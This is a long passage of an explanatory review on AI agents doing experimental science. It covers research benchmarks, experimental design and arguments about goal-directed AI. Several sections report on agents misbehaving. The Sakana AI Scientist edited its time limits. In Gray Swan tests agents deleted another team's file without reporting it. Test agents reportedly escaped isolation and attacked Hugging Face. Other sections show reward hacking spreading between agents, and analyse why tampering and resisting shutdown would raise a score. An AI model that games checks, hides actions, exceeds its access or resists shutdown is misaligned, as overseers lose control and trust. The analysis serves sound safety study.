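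The main measure is similar to the acceleration factor for self-driving laboratories, but it counts computing time instead of experiments. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

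The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent progress has therefore mainly been in reaching good results with less computation.

Longer thinking between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 generate at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the usual version, but the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

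Experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

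None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the scientific literature. The more efficient attempts mostly combined known methods. But none of the experts' submissions contained a new component either, so these tasks may not have required one.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference between these studies comes from the age of the models. The strongest model in CausaLab, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025, when the faster growth in TasteVal began. In DiscoverPhysics, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the single-attempt pass rate from 0.9% to 21.7%. The newer models in TasteVal might do much better in the invented worlds too.

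The tasks also differ in the feedback they give. In TasteVal, every submission gets a score that closely predicts the final result, so a model can see whether a change has helped. In DiscoverPhysics, a model can see how well its equation fits, but it isn't told that the world contains an invisible particle, so it has to think of that possibility and design an experiment to test it.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of feedback by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The baseline also came from experts who could see their scores, and they might have been slower without them too.

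An agent's results also depend on its existing knowledge. A model trained on thousands of machine-learning papers can make good progress in TasteVal by combining their methods, but in an invented world, relying on what it learned in training can lead it to assume familiar laws that don't apply.

### Training on whole campaigns

The models that stopped too early in CausaLab needed an incentive to keep experimenting more than they needed a better way to score the next experiment. Training a model on complete campaigns and rewarding it only for the final answer is one way to provide that incentive.

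In the earlier two-sample problem, a reward after each experiment would give no credit for identifying the first sample, while a reward at the end would credit both identifications. Deep Adaptive Design trains small networks on the same principle, and *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) extends amortised design to language models. As with the small networks, training can lengthen the planning horizon without any search at run time.

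Wiemann and colleagues see some scope for this kind of training in DiscoverPhysics. Models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, so they sometimes find a successful strategy that rewards could make more common. But the researchers warn that a model might get better at these worlds without getting better at science in general.

Physical experiments are a slower source of rewards. Smith and colleagues believe that Ginkgo's laboratory produces enough data for reinforcement learning. But training a model to plan whole campaigns requires results from many completed campaigns, and the 36,000 recipes all belonged to one. Simulators can supply far more campaigns, but the model may learn strategies that work only in the simulation.

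### Is the limitation built in?

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that larger models and more elaborate software won't be enough for autonomous discovery in natural science, where a test may take months and the result still needs interpretation. They accept that language models are useful assistants and that autonomous discovery may be possible in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof in seconds.

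They identify four obstacles:

- AI draws researchers towards problems that are easy to measure, and people still have to decide which problems matter.
- Published papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical knowledge that scientists use in the laboratory.
- Training on human preferences makes models favour conventional ideas.
- Most tests reward single predictions instead of long investigations that include physical experiments.

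To test the third point, they asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on 102 papers in materials science and biology. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. For the materials papers, ten answers from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses, and ten answers from ten models contained only 3.6. A laboratory would therefore gain little variety by consulting several models. The experiment didn't compare the models with scientists, who might also have similar ideas after reading the same paper.

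Bisht and colleagues also cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs. The underlying model explained 41.4% of the variation in success, while the software around it explained 1.5%.

The other results in this section partly contradict the claim that software can't fix such failures. BED-LLM more than doubled success rates in over half of its tests without changing the language model. But it did so by keeping an explicit record of which hypotheses fit the evidence. This is close to what Bisht and colleagues recommend, which is a lasting record of the system's beliefs that gives each hypothesis a probability and that the system uses to pick the next experiment by EIG. The extra tools that Rowstron and Chadha gave Albert did not enforce consistent beliefs, and they helped much less.

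The claim that better models won't be enough looks weaker, because the large improvements in DiscoverPhysics and TasteVal came from newer models without an explicit posterior. But those tests ran on computers, where experiments are quick and results are clear. The protein experiments were physical, and their results influenced later designs, but people had defined the problem and a machine could measure success by the brightness of a well. Bisht and colleagues would count this as assistance, not autonomous science.

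Their case is strongest on the choice of problem. People set the goal in every test described here, and TasteVal excludes this skill by design. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), a November 2026 test on political science, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Good questions are also harder to score than good experiments. Anthropic built a test from researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety studies, and estimated that human researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

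## What an experimental objective gives a machine reason to do

Even when people choose the question, the score they give a machine can favour actions they never intended. Here, a program has a reason to do something if doing it would raise the program's score, whether or not the program wants anything. How far such reasons extend depends on which actions the system can consider, how far ahead it evaluates their results, and whether it keeps the same aim from one task to the next.

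### How far a goal reaches

An optimiser that picks among 500 recipes to get the highest yield can only name a recipe. More money or a better sensor might lead to higher yields, but the optimiser has no option to get either, or to keep running when someone switches it off. Making it much better at predicting yields would not give it those options.

Now suppose an engineer adds one of the yield meter's settings to the variables the optimiser controls. The setting multiplies every reading, so at 1.2 a recipe with a true yield of 70 reads as 84. The optimiser would learn to turn this setting up just as it learns to turn up the temperature, because both raise the readings. It would do this without any concept of cheating, even with a horizon of one experiment.

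A longer horizon matters for actions whose benefits come later. A program whose objective ends on Friday has no reason to order an instrument that arrives on Monday, but a program with a persistent aim has reason to order it and to keep itself running until then. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists a narrower scope of action and a shorter planning horizon among the ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. The meter example suggests that a short horizon offers little protection if a harmful action raises the score immediately.

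Nobody writes out a list of actions for a language-model agent, so it's harder to tell which ones it will consider. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue, two researchers discuss an AI that can complete a six-month machine-learning project. One thinks the AI might know how to hack into a server for more processors and still never consider doing it, because it has learned to combine the methods that human researchers use. The other replies that research constantly requires noticing what is missing and finding a way to get it, and that a truly new project would contain more than ten steps that differ more from the training data than taking over the processors would. The first has no refutation but isn't sure that an intuitive sense of "different" predicts what a trained system will do.

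### How a wish for information becomes a reason to get resources

The table applies to the earlier problem of finding out whether two samples differ. It gives the most information a program can expect, both when it can run only the unreliable comparison and when it can also identify the form in a single sample.

| Runs available | Comparison only (bits) | Comparison or identification (bits) |
|---|---|---|
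| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 1 |

Suppose the laboratory has paid for one run, and the program has the extra option of securing another. With only the comparison available, that option is worth 0.10 bits. If the program can also identify samples, the option is worth 0.88 bits, because two identifications settle the question. The program's objective doesn't mention budgets, but the program has a reason to seek a larger one because it is scored on information, can secure another run, and plans far enough ahead to count what that run would reveal. A greedy program would assign the option no value, because securing a run reveals nothing by itself.

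If someone plans to switch the program off after the first run, preventing that is worth 0.10 bits by the same arithmetic.

The score doesn't distinguish between permitted and forbidden ways of getting the run, either. Suppose the run is worth 0.10 bits. If the head of the laboratory approves half of all requests, asking is worth 0.05 bits. Editing the software that counts the runs is worth the full 0.10 bits if it always works. The program will rank the edit above the request unless its designers make the edit impossible or subtract a penalty for it.

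But once the program has identified both samples, it gains nothing from another run. A program that can only compare the samples gains less from each run than from the one before. If an extra run carried a penalty of 0.2 bits, that program would have no reason to secure one, although a program that could identify samples still would. A narrow question can limit how much a program has reason to acquire, while a question such as how all of chemistry works would leave something to learn for a very long time.

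The statistician I. J. Good published a more general version of the argument as a theorem in 1966. Free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) extends this reasoning and finds some support for the idea that acquiring resources is useful for many final goals. The same reasoning applies to an extra experimental run, which a program can leave unused if it doesn't need it.

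Instrumental convergence is the claim that many final goals lead to the same subgoals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that AI agents would disempower humanity. The two-sample problem illustrates the gap between a weak version and a strong one, because it gives a program a reason to secure one more run but falls far short of giving it a reason to take over the laboratory.

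### High scores without useful knowledge

The adjustable yield meter is a simple case of measurement tampering. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study the general case by asking which kinds of agent would use a delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them.

An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists, so let P be the probability it gives to that. Using the box then earns at least P on average. Suppose that honest work in a world with a box earns an average of r. In a world without a box, honest work can't earn more than 1, so its overall average is at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

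P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns half the maximum, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.

An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction would also use the box. It would feed itself a simple sequence, predict every item correctly and learn nothing further about the world.

A system can get a similar result without tampering if it is free to choose a convenient question. One that scores points for correct predictions could keep predicting whether ice will melt in boiling water. A score based on information instead favors answers that are hard to predict, even when they are unimportant. Reading an unknown ten-digit serial number on a bottle gives 33 bits, while finding out which of two drugs works better gives at most one. Expected information gain (EIG) avoids this only if people specify what the information should be about.

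Experimenting can also lead a system to tamper with its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent whose operator types its reward into a computer. The agent might have two theories that fit everything it has seen: reward depends on satisfying the operator, or it depends only on the number typed. To find out which is right, the agent would have to tamper, getting a high number entered without satisfying the operator. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from this experiment because it could adjust its strategy to the result. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst prediction among its plausible theories. It would expect little reward from tampering, because the first theory predicts little.

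### Knowledge-seeking agents

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes a theoretical agent whose only aim is to learn. Its goal is to explore its world as well as possible, so it doesn't need a teacher to give it rewards.

The agent treats every computer program that might be generating its observations as a theory of the world. Its score is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of its actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that fit that history. The agent scores well by ruling out as many programs as it can by some distant time, so it plans over a long horizon.

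Ring and Orseau consider four kinds of agent and argue that only the knowledge-seeker would not keep using the delusion box. The agent wrote the box's instructions itself, so it can't learn anything new about the outside world from the output. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

Bill Hibbard replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that their arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. He also objected that the knowledge-seeker's score and horizon are too specialised to help with the many other agents people might design. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he pointed out that the argument may depend on the box being unable to produce truly random observations. Random static is unpredictable, so it would keep ruling out programs forever, and uncertainty sampling has the same flaw.

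In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter changed the score to expected information gain about which world the agent is in. They show that the new agent doesn't count noise as information and learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. The two versions are the same when the possible worlds contain no randomness (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016).

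Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. A planner with a long horizon has reason to do this, because an agent stuck in a trap has little left to learn. But an agent can avoid a trap only if its beliefs include some indication that an action might lead to one.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents that eventually act as well as possible in any computable world. To guarantee this, an agent must keep testing actions it has already rejected, in case the world has changed. They prove that if no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever, the agent will eventually either destroy itself or become unable to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitation. The theorem is about agents that maximise reward, so it doesn't directly cover the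 2013 agent, but it does cover two designs that explore in bursts by maximising expected information gain. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when there is more to learn.

A knowledge-seeking agent has one aim for its whole existence, plans far ahead, and has no restriction on which actions count toward that aim. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that if its surroundings could alter its code, it would try to survive in order to keep learning, although survival would not become its only aim. By the reasoning in the two-sample problem, it would also have a reason to acquire instruments and computers. The agent's design keeps it from fooling itself with false measurements, but does not keep it from competing with people for resources, which it might use to read serial numbers.

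### Cheating by real agents

An early case of an AI research system changing its own limits came from the Tokyo company Sakana AI in August 2024. Its system, the AI Scientist, used language models to write and run machine-learning experiments. When some experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. On another occasion, it changed a script so that the script kept launching itself.

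The time limit was in code that the system could edit, so changing it resembles the edit that secures a second run in the two-sample problem. But programmers often raise a time limit when a program exceeds it. A model trained on their code could do the same by imitation, without working out how much the extra time would help.

Newer tests measure how often agents cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives agents ordinary computer tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The table shows some of the results.

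| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), but the models had the same opportunities to cheat and used them at very different rates, so opportunity alone doesn't determine whether an agent will cheat. Greater ability doesn't determine it either. NIST, the US standards agency, cites tests with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, but in Gray Swan's tests the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

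Some agents go far beyond their assigned task. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's scoring program. This looks like means–end reasoning with a very wide range of actions. But the agents could have done all of this to score well on a single test, so it doesn't show that they had a goal that would outlast the test.

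Cheating can carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Some agents first saw a teammate's cheat that the checker had accepted. When they moved on to a new problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. Learning what the checker would accept can't be the whole explanation, because in other experiments most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected by the checker.

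A habit can also persist without being a goal. *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions more often, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. When models misrepresent their work, their written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive. Both patterns could reflect a general tendency to produce something that looks like success, although written reasoning may leave out part of what drives the behaviour.

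It would be stronger evidence of a persistent goal if an agent accepted a lower score on one task to gain something it could use in the next. Vaid's experiments can't detect this because they measure how often agents cheat, not what they give up to do it.

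## The argument that an autonomous scientist must pursue goals

People chose the question in every study described so far, and in most they also chose which actions were available. Some researchers think this can't work for large, original research, because a system that did such research by itself would need an outcome goal and the freedom to work out how to achieve it. The dispute goes back to a proposal for building AI that would never carry out its own plans.

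### A program that recommends without acting

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

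Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky argued that programmers can usually separate the calculation from the execution, so they could build even a very intelligent AI as a tool.

A tool of this kind is still a planner, because it compares actions by their predicted results. Minerva was close to this kind of tool, since chemists decided after each plate whether to run another.

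This idea is harder to apply to science, because a program may need new data before it can score its options well. Karnofsky answered that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and leave people to collect it. It might also take a few simple, safe actions itself, such as looking things up online. People could drop a step of human review once experience showed that the tool worked well without it.

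Review protects people only if they can recognise a bad plan. *Tools versus agents* describes an AI that, when asked to prevent human suffering, proposes killing everyone as one plan and curing all diseases as another. Anyone would know which of these to reject, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that many plans would be impossible to check. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

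Karnofsky had also thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) dropped the assumption that they had strong reasons to be unconcerned.

### Learning by choosing what to learn from

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons. One is economic. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, speeding up the trading program can at most double the speed of decisions, so companies will want to remove the person.

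The other reason is that agents will be better at learning, even when the user only wants a prediction. Branwen points out that a learning system can benefit from choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, and which experiments to run. Each of these choices is an action, and a system that learns to make them well should outperform one that takes whatever data it is given.

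A simple search shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose a reaction works below some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees and fails above it. A chemist who always tests the middle of the remaining range can locate the threshold to within one degree in ten tests. Testing at random temperatures would typically take more than a thousand tests, because few of them would fall near the threshold.

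Branwen also cites AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in recorded human games, which brought it to a professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the human games.

Results from the design methods support Branwen's claim that choosing data improves learning. Trained policies gained more information than random measurements did, and the two best models in DiscoverPhysics learned more when they placed the particles themselves. But the benefit depends on what the system is trying to learn. Branwen writes that adaptive bandits both lower regret and identify the best arm more accurately, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that no single method can be best at both in the long run.

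Choosing data also requires much less than full autonomy. The temperature search maximises expected information gain (EIG) one test at a time, so it is a planner only in the weakest sense, and all it can do is choose a temperature. AlphaGo looks further ahead but can only make legal moves. Most of Branwen's examples are similarly narrow, such as a program that chooses its own training images. They are evidence that a good learner makes choices, but not that it needs a wide range of actions or an outcome goal.

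### What the superset proof assumes

Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. Every policy available to a tool is therefore available to an agent, and adding options can't lower the maximum:

max U(π) over agent policies ≥ max U(π) over tool policies

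The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible policies, while a real system must find a good policy with limited data and computation. Branwen acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to make exploring worthwhile.

Those conditions can fail. In CausaLab, GPT-5.2 made worse predictions when it could run experiments than when it could only read earlier measurements, even though it could have ignored the option to experiment. The experiments did improve its map of causes.

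The proof also assumes that a higher score is better for the user. An optimiser that can adjust its own yield meter will get readings at least as high as one that can't, but its recipes may be no better.

The result also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. Suppose a tool recommends an experiment, a chemist runs exactly that experiment, and the tool uses the result to recommend another. An agent with the same equipment might work faster and make fewer handling mistakes, but it would learn the same things from the same experiments. Branwen's argument is strongest against a tool that has to learn from a fixed dataset, whereas Karnofsky's tool could request more data.

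### From a large project to a stored outcome

Branwen's argument is about learning in general. Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, make a more specific argument about science. They consider projects as large as the Manhattan Project or curing cancer, and AI that would do nearly all the work or make it about 30 times as fast. They reason as follows:

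1. People can specify such a project only by its outcome, because nobody yet knows the steps.
2. The project will run into many kinds of obstacles that nobody can foresee.
3. No system can work out a response to every possible obstacle in advance.
4. A capable system must therefore store some description of the outcome and work out how to reach it as obstacles appear.
5. It must also learn new facts and skills along the way, and largely decide for itself what to learn.

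They conclude that the system will behave approximately as a consequentialist, choosing actions for their outcomes. They accept that AI can do simpler useful work, such as writing relatively easy code, without posing this danger. The success of a recipe optimiser therefore doesn't refute their argument.

Barnett and Gillen compare giving someone exact instructions for baking a cake with asking for a cake and leaving the person to work out the steps. Nobody can write exact instructions for curing cancer, so people can only specify the project by its outcome, for example a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

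One objection is that people could split a large project into small questions, each with its own limited objective. This can work on a large scale. Putera quotes a 2026 account of a team of Claude agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. They kept the statement of each theorem separate from its proof, and the program Lean checked the finished work. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem is one of Barnett and Gillen's own examples of a large project. But the agents' plan closely followed Andrew Wiles's original proof, a route already known to work.

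In new research, deciding how to divide up the project is part of the problem, and later questions depend on earlier discoveries. Barnett and Gillen cite Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who worked out how nerve cells produce electrical signals. Their experiments required inserting electrodes into a nerve fibre, which was possible only because someone had noticed that some squid have unusually large nerve fibres. A list of questions written before that discovery would probably have left out the crucial experiment.

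Another objection is that an AI could produce theories while people put them into practice. If its training rewarded a reactor design for meeting written criteria, whether or not anyone built the reactor, the training would not directly favour designs that persuade people to build them. Scientist AI relies on a related separation between explaining the world and acting on it. CausaLab offers some support for dividing the work, because GPT-5-mini predicted much better when the researchers gave it the results of well-chosen experiments. Somebody still had to choose those experiments, but a different program could do that.

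Self-driving laboratories break down in ways that are hard to foresee, and an autonomous scientist would have to respond to such obstacles. The graduate student who gets the A-Lab running again knows what its experiments are meant to achieve and can judge whether a repair will help. A laboratory without people would need another way to make that judgment.

Preparing every response in advance quickly becomes impossible. A project with 20 stages and ten possible obstacles at each stage has 10^20 possible histories, but it will follow only one of them. If the right response depends on everything that has happened so far, a complete plan has to cover them all. Barnett and Gillen argue that it takes far less computation to wait and solve only the problems that arise.

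A trained network can choose experiments without storing a separate entry for every history. Deep Adaptive Design responds sensibly, without searching, to results that never appeared in its training. Precomputed strategies can therefore cover more situations than a count of histories suggests, as long as those situations resemble the training. But trained policies did badly with kinds of data their training had not covered, and a planner that searched during the campaign did better when a new budget restricted the experiments.

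These results support the claim that a system facing unfamiliar obstacles needs to compute new strategies as it goes. They give less support to the further claim that it must represent an outcome to bring about in the world. The planner with the budget was still trying to gain information, and it could choose only from designs that people allowed. Bai and colleagues' laboratory agents come closer to what Barnett and Gillen describe. The agent that designed and printed a bottle holder needed to represent a result in the physical world, although people had set the larger goal.

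### Constraints and degrees

Barnett and Gillen define a consequentialist goal in terms of mutual information, the same quantity that gives EIG. In simplified notation, a goal is consequentialist if

I(actions; success | final state) ≈ 0

Once an observer knows the final state, the actions that led to it reveal almost nothing more about whether the system succeeded. Suppose the goal is to have a vial of a pure compound on the bench by Friday. A program that makes the compound and a program that takes it from the laboratory next door both succeed, because both put the same vial on the bench by then.

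A constraint works the other way round:

I(final state; compliance | actions and states along the way) ≈ 0

If the rule is never to take materials from another laboratory, the observer needs to know what the program did to tell whether it followed the rule, and seeing the vial on Friday doesn't help. Barnett and Gillen allow a system to have requirements on both its results and its actions, so they don't claim that it must pursue its goal by any means necessary.

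But they warn that simple constraints are easy to get around. Someone can obey a rule against false statements and still mislead by telling only part of the truth. Similarly, a program that may not take the vial itself might ask a visitor to fetch it. To prevent this, a rule has to refer to the result it is meant to avoid, such as another laboratory losing its materials, which makes it more like an outcome goal.

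Consequentialism is also a matter of degree. Barnett and Gillen give the example of a walking robot that recovers from a gentle push but can't get up after a fall. It pursues the outcome of walking forward, but can overcome only small obstacles. They think a system capable of large scientific projects must be able to overcome a much wider range of obstacles, though it doesn't have to be a perfect planner.

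Their definition applies to some very limited programs. An optimiser scored only on the strength of its best sample at the end of a campaign has a consequentialist goal, even though all it can do is name recipes. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't by itself show that a system will seek money or resist shutdown. To show that, the argument has to rely on the variety of obstacles, because a system that can deal with almost any obstacle must be able to consider a similarly wide range of actions.

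### Who decides what to learn?

New science requires knowledge and skills that no training could have included. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods to carry out difficult calculations. Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI doing comparable work would have to notice what it lacked and find a way to learn it.

A person could direct this learning, but Barnett and Gillen expect that to be much slower. The person would have to understand both the problem and the AI's abilities, and keep up even when the AI explored ideas that led nowhere. If the AI told the person what to teach it next, and the person agreed without understanding why, the AI would in effect be directing its own learning, though the person might still be able to block something obviously harmful.

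Branwen's point about trading programs helps show how much waiting for human decisions could limit a project's speed. If a fraction h of a project's original duration consists of human decisions that can't be made any faster, the project can speed up by at most a factor of 1/h. For a 30-fold speedup, human decisions can take up at most 3.3% of the original time, or about 36 days in a three-year project.

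The same arithmetic limits what a laboratory can gain by removing people. If an experiment takes a week and a person needs an hour to approve the next one, approval adds only 0.6% to the time. If the experiment is a one-minute simulation, approval makes each cycle 61 times as long. Human direction therefore slows computational research proportionally much more than slow laboratory work. Approving experiments in batches reduces the delay further. Six approvals would have covered all six rounds of GPT-5's protein experiments. However, an hour may not be enough to understand a complicated proposal, and this part of Barnett and Gillen's objection remains even when there is plenty of time.

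"Self-directed learning" can mean choosing questions about a defined unknown or deciding what needs to be learned in the first place. In BED-LLM, an ordinary program with no outcome goal did the first. It chose questions by EIG, without a person directing it, and chose better than the language model did. This works when someone has defined what the system needs to find out. It doesn't cover the second kind of learning, which Barnett and Gillen have in mind, such as learning a new branch of mathematics because the current approach has failed.

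### Can a system produce good plans without being dangerous?

In a 2021 written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky argued that doing science involves planning, because a scientist has to search for an experiment whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. He accepted that an AI might be less dangerous if it only analysed data it had no part in collecting, rather than running experiments. But he couldn't see how such an AI could do enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI.

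Ngo proposed an AI that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and writes a plan for it. It would reason about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction made sense and might make the system somewhat safer. But he argued that if someone described the real world to it, it would produce plans for the real world, and carrying them out would take only a small piece of extra software. In his view, the danger comes from the search for a powerful plan, whoever executes it.

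*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* develops this view in a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth argues that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, many of the plans near the top would involve acquiring resources, often in ways that harm people. A person could inspect the plans and reject the bad ones, but might have to read a huge number before finding a good one, and might not recognise every danger.

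Ngo replied that the same reasoning seems to apply to winning a game of chess, where it clearly fails. He listed harder tasks, including proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and taking over the galaxy. He was willing to accept the argument for the last task. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so we can't use it to tell where in this range of tasks the danger begins.

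Ngo thought the important question was how agentic the *first* AI able to do a task would be. He argued that evolution shaped humans to pursue goals in the world much more than to do abstract science, so a machine might surpass humans at science while remaining much worse at gaining power. Yudkowsky thought these abilities were too closely connected to rely on this. He compared the problem to building a system that could drive only red cars. That might be possible, but the first system that training produced would probably be able to drive blue cars too.

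One reply to Ngo was that a chess program is safe because programmers can describe every permitted move. Most of the successful design methods have the same advantage, since they choose from a list of doses, recipes or compounds. Where experiments have diminishing returns, even a greedy choice has a guaranteed minimum performance. These methods show that a search for informative experiments can be useful even when its permitted actions are very limited, but they can't show that a system could cure cancer within equally narrow limits. GPT-5 went slightly beyond its list by proposing new ingredients, but Ginkgo's staff decided which ones to buy.

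### How much can prediction do?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reason to doubt that agents will be better learners. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compares a large language model to a forklift, which does the heavy lifting for whoever operates it. He argues that most of the model's ability comes from learning to predict text in a fixed dataset, which takes the great majority of the computation used to build it. A relatively small addition then turns the predictor into a chatbot or a trading agent.

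Fixed data has an advantage in scale. Language models learn from trillions of predictions, while a system that had to run a trillion one-minute experiments one after another would need about 1.9 million years. Barak doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them, but he expects them to depend on large predictors that learned mostly without acting.

The study by Ríos-García and colleagues is consistent with this, since the underlying model explained far more of the variation in agents' success than the software around it. But the share of computation spent on prediction doesn't measure how much each part contributes to a discovery. BED-LLM's small addition, for example, made GPT-4o far more successful at 20 Questions. Existing text also doesn't contain the results of experiments that nobody has run.

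If Barak is right, a system can acquire much of its scientific ability before anyone gives it goals. That weakens Branwen's claim that intelligence itself depends on being an agent. But Barak's view is less reassuring about what happens later, because a company with an excellent predictor could easily make the small addition that turns it into an agent, without building a new kind of intelligence.

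### Goals that last for one task

Even if a system needs an outcome goal to finish a project, it may not need to keep that goal afterwards. Barnett and Gillen consider an AI that reads a puzzle's description, adopts the solution as its goal, and takes a new goal from the next puzzle. A Bayesian optimiser does much the same when a laboratory gives it a new objective for each campaign.

Barnett and Gillen doubt that this arrangement would remain stable in a very capable system. Replacing the system's current goal would usually make that goal harder to achieve, so the system would have a reason to prevent the change. But this reason depends on the goal's scope. If the goal is to solve one puzzle, replacing it after the puzzle is solved doesn't interfere with it.

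They also describe a less deliberate failure. An AI that learned to take its goals from text might do so reliably in short training exercises, but during a much longer project it might come across a passage that resembles a puzzle description and start trying to solve that puzzle instead. They think the system would most likely stop working properly, but that it might also pursue the mistaken goal competently.

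The laboratory evidence mostly concerns short tasks, where replacing the goal is easy, but the Manhattan Project took three years, and thousands of people have spent decades trying to cure cancer. If a single system took on such a project as one task, its goal could last for years even if it ended with the task. The system would then have time to benefit from acquiring resources and a reason to avoid being switched off before it finished. Limiting each goal to one task therefore offers much more protection if people can also divide the project into short tasks.

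## Scientist AI: choosing experiments without seeking outcomes

Scientist AI is meant to be a very capable system that does scientific work without being given a goal of bringing about some outcome, even during a single task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the design in 2025. One part produces theories, a second uses them to answer questions, and a third proposes experiments for people to run.

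### Competing theories and a predictor without memory

The first part, the world model, is a neural network that generates causal explanations of the available data. It produces theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so it keeps producing alternatives as long as they fit the data. Simpler theories have higher prior probabilities, with each extra bit needed to write a theory down halving its prior.

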